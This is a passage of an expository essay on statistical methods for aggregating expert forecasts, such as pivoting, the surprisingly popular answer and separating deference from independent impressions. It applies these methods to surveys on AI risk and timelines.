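Palley and Soll therefore also propose minimal pivoting, which moves the estimate by the difference, without dividing it. In the example this gives 8.86. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, doubles the correction, which gives 8.32. He proves that, in this model and with a large group, doubling is the biggest correction that never has a higher expected squared error than the plain average, however much private evidence there is. The right correction is always at least as large as the difference, so moving by twice the difference can overshoot by no more than the plain average undershoots. Under these conditions neither version is expected to do worse than the plain average, but in this example even the larger correction removes less than a quarter of the excess.

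### How well pivoting works

In Palley and Soll's main experiment, people predicted how many heads a biased coin would show in 100 flips. Everyone first saw the same sample of flips, and some or all also saw an additional sample. The table gives typical errors (root mean squared errors) from Rilling's reanalysis of these and other experiments.

| What people estimated | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
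|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, everyone saw different private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Heads, only some people saw private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Heads, some people saw the same additional flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Chance of winning a basketball game (round of 64) | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

Neutral pivoting beat the plain average in all twelve of Rilling's datasets. It did best on tasks designed to meet its assumptions, and halved the average squared error when everyone had different private flips. The improvement was 9% for calories, 12% for groceries and under 1% for the basketball games. Rilling also calculated, with hindsight, which correction would have worked best. It was more than twice as large as the minimal correction in nine of the twelve datasets, including six where it was more than five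 times as large.

Pivoting assumes that each piece of evidence is known either to everyone or to just one person. It also assumes that everyone who has private evidence has equally good evidence, and that everybody knows roughly how much private evidence the others have, weighs all the evidence correctly and reports honestly. Experts on catastrophe don't fit these assumptions well, because they belong to clusters whose members share evidence that outsiders lack. The third row of the table covers this case, and the gain there was fairly small.

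Pivoting also can't correct a bad way of reasoning that everyone applies to all their evidence, though it does protect against misleading shared evidence. Suppose the nine shared observations in the example were all too high by 3. The plain average would rise from 9.4 to 12.1, but the full method's estimate would rise only from 4.5 to 4.7, because the private observations contradict the shared ones. If everyone instead read every observation, shared and private, as 3 too high, their answers and predictions would rise together, and the estimate would be 7.5, the full 3 too high.

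Minimal pivoting also has trouble with rare events. Palley and Soll found that people's answers and predictions both shifted toward 50 heads, possibly because participants expected coins to be fair. As a result, the method tended to help less when a coin nearly always landed the same way. It can also give impossible probabilities. If a group's average answer is 5% and its average prediction is 12%, minimal pivoting gives −2%. The same calculation in log-odds gives 2%, but the experiments used ordinary percentages, so they didn't test this version.

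The method in Peker's *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (2022) avoids impossible results by always choosing an answer that somebody gave. It finds the share of people who predicted an average above the actual one. If 80% did, it chooses the answer that 80% of respondents' own answers exceed. On the coin data, its errors were 30% to 50% smaller than those of the mean or median, and with more than 30 people it was the most accurate method he tested. But its result can't fall outside the range of the answers. In the example with 109 observations, if the private observations were all close to 4, almost everyone would answer between 9 and 10, so choosing one of their answers couldn't give a result near 4.5.

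### Answers that are more popular than expected

A related method works for questions with a few possible answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to vote and to predict how others will vote. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia isn't the capital, and 90% would if it is. People know these percentages but are unsure which case is real, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Only 60% actually do, so "no" gets more votes than predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

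Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. In the Philadelphia survey, both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions for which ideal respondents would cast the same votes with the same confidence, even though the correct answers are opposite. The two cases differ only in what respondents predict about other people's answers.

They tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where respondents mostly predicted that the vote would split almost evenly, which gave the method little information to use.

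The artworks are the case most like a rare catastrophe. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they tend to guess low when pricing an unfamiliar one. A typical professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each guess was reasonable on its own, but voting counted the rarity of expensive art once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Forecasters who all start from the fact that humanity has never gone extinct could have the same problem.

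The method picks an answer rather than estimating a probability, so it could go badly wrong on a direct question about extinction. If 8% of respondents said that AI will cause human extinction and the group had predicted that 5% would, the surprisingly popular answer would be yes, even though a few careless respondents could have produced the gap. The method would work better on a question such as whether current evidence puts the risk above 1%. Prelec and colleagues suggest a similar rewording for forecasts, because the answer that best fits the available evidence may still turn out to be false.

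### What an organiser can use before anything resolves

Minimal pivoting, neutral pivoting, Peker's method and the surprisingly popular method need only the survey's answers. Full pivoting also works without a known outcome, but the organiser must know or estimate how much of the evidence is private.

Other methods depend on outcomes. In *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, Peker (2022) proposes paying everyone for the accuracy of the group's average instead of their own answer. Well-informed people then have a reason to exaggerate their private evidence, because they know the average will give it too little weight. On average, they did so in his coin experiments. In *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use an algorithm that learns from the results of earlier decisions how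 to use each expert's advice, even when the expert does worse than chance. Neither approach would work for human extinction, because there are no earlier results to learn from and nobody would be alive to receive payment.

Organisers can still reward honest answers straight away. Prelec and colleagues recommend a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for accurately predicting how others will answer and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. They suggest it for controversial topics, where a respondent might deliberately predict few votes for a favourite answer to make it look surprisingly popular.

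But pivoting may still produce a bad estimate, and researchers can't check it without a known outcome. They know that pivoting improved the coin estimates because they knew how often each coin landed heads. Surveys of AI researchers have an extra problem because their results are public. Respondents who remember a median of 5% may repeat it as their prediction of others' answers. The gap between answers and predictions would then mostly show how opinion had changed since the last survey, and pivoting would wrongly count that change as private evidence.

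Predictions take little time, so an organiser could reasonably ask for them anyway and publish the adjusted estimate beside the ordinary one. A large gap between the two would be a reason to ask people what private evidence they have, but not a good enough reason to replace the survey's result.

### Recording where an estimate comes from

More directly, a survey can ask people how they arrived at their numbers. The Effective Altruism Forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argues that people in that community treat each other's forecasts as independent although "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". It recommends saying where a forecast comes from. For example, someone might explain that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model without checking all its assumptions, or that they trust Cotra because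 she seems to have thought most about timelines.

A survey can gather more independent information by asking for an independent impression first and an adjusted estimate second. Suppose the errors in 100 people's independent impressions have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. Each person then moves halfway toward the same leader's estimate, which is as accurate as theirs and whose error also has a correlation of 0.3 with each of theirs. The average of the independent impressions is as accurate as the average of 3.3 independent experts, while the average of the adjusted estimates is only as accurate as that of 2.1. An organiser who asks only for a final number gets the less accurate average and can't recover the other one.

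Collecting independent impressions removes only the dependence that comes from deference. The post's author points out in a comment that an independent impression can and should include other people's arguments if the person finds them convincing. In the example, n\* stays at 3.3 instead of rising to 100 because people still share evidence and arguments.

People may also be unable to say what they would think on their own. One commenter describes hearing technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away. Listeners may believe the reasons persuaded them when they mostly trusted the speaker, and they may never hear the counterarguments. Another commenter often asked people who they were deferring to, and got either no answer or only that they had heard a lot of people say it. The question would therefore need an "I don't know" option, and its answers would probably understate deference.

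Some people also reject a view because of who holds it. A third commenter calls this anti-deference and gives the example of Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning. If people in AI safety dismiss him, his scepticism could make them expect advanced AI sooner. Their errors would then depend on his, just as a follower's errors depend on a leader's. A survey could therefore ask respondents whose views they discount as well as whose they follow.

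A survey organiser can also ask respondents to list the sources they used. If 60 of 100 people relied on the same report and someone later finds a serious mistake in it, the organiser can recalculate the result without those 60 or ask them to answer again. The organiser can also use the lists to group people into clusters, but can't tell from a shared source how strongly their errors are correlated.

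Organisers can also ask experts to judge each premise of an argument separately. Suppose two experts both put a risk at 5%. One thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build a dangerous system and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, while the other puts these chances at 10% and 50%. If organisers asked only for the overall risk, the two experts would appear to agree. If someone then builds the system, the first expert's estimate becomes 10% and the second's 50%.

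Asking about each premise separately also lets an organiser replace a bad judgment and keep a good one. The biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 misjudged when a language model would match a top team of virologists, but readers could still use their separate estimate of the risk if one did, a question in the experts' own field. When an argument covers several fields, an organiser could ask specialists only about the premises they know best.

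Like Carlsmith's premises, the framework may omit some routes to disaster. Respondents should therefore give their overall estimate before they see the premises, and be able to add routes the organiser missed.

### Why people should still defer

Anyone who has to make a decision alone should still defer. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, moving halfway to the leader's estimate cuts each person's own error variance from 1 to 0.65, although it raises the variance of the group's average from 0.31 to 0.48.

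Deference can even improve the average if the leader knows something that the followers don't. Suppose the leader's error variance is half as large as a follower's, and the leader's errors are unrelated to theirs. When everyone moves halfway toward this leader, the variance of the average falls from 0.31 to 0.20 and n\* rises from 3.3 to 5.0, because the followers' answers now include evidence that their own impressions lacked. An organiser who has the independent impressions and the leader's estimate can do slightly better by choosing how much weight to give the leader.

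A story in the comments on the forum post shows both sides. In about 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain capability, and almost none of them could explain why. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, some of whom had in turn heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Those people were right to listen to Hassabis, but a survey that counted them as a dozen separate forecasters would have made one person's opinion look like a consensus. (The commenter no longer remembered what the capability was, and people tend to remember predictions that came true.)

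### Discussion, and why first answers matter

Discussion can spread private information or erase the independence of people's answers, and the result can look the same from outside. Suppose the 100 people in the pivoting example meet. They will all end up at 4.5 if everyone describes their private observation, but at 9.4 if they exchange only their numbers and move to the average. Either way, they would report complete agreement. If just five people describe their private observations, the average answer falls to 7.6, which is better than 9.4 but still leaves out most of what the group knows.

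Real groups often don't exchange their private evidence. *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds* (Tausczik and Boons) discusses shared information bias, a well-documented tendency of small groups to focus on facts their members already share. A fact that many people know is more likely to come up, and others can confirm it when it does. *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016) notes that most experiments have found no dramatic gain in accuracy from letting people share information before they answer, although idealised examples suggest there should sometimes be one.

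Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) tracked how much public information users looked at before making a forecast. When users looked at more, their individual forecasts were more accurate but the group's consensus was less accurate. Because users chose how much to look at, this pattern could have had other causes, so Da and Huang also ran experiments that restricted what randomly selected users could see. Independent forecasts again produced a better consensus, and Estimize switched to a "blind" platform in November 2015.

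The trade-off may be different for surveys about catastrophe. Their experts don't get the frequent results that earnings forecasters do, so discussion may be the only way to expose a bad argument. The organiser therefore has good reason to want both independent answers and discussion of the reasons behind them.

In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, people give estimates with justifications, the organiser shares the justifications with the group, and everyone answers again. Sharing the justifications without the estimates would reduce the temptation to move toward the average, but wouldn't remove it entirely, because readers can often guess the estimate from the justification.

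Writing good reasons takes effort, so people need an incentive to do it. Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying each expert according to how much their report improves a supervisor's predictions. The supervisor commits in advance to ignoring any number that comes without an explanation. The payments normally depend on the outcome, but the researchers also discuss an extension for questions that never get a definite answer.

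Before any discussion, the organiser should privately collect and keep each person's answer and their prediction of the average answer. The predictions are useless for pivoting once people have seen the others' numbers. Lorenz and colleagues could measure how social influence had changed people's estimates only because they had the first round to compare with.

Having both rounds also helps show why people changed their minds. If they moved toward an estimate only when its author gave a new reason, the discussion was probably spreading information. If they moved toward the best-known participant regardless of the reasons, the first-round answers are probably better to average. If some of the survey's nearer-term questions resolve, the organiser can check which round's answers were more accurate.
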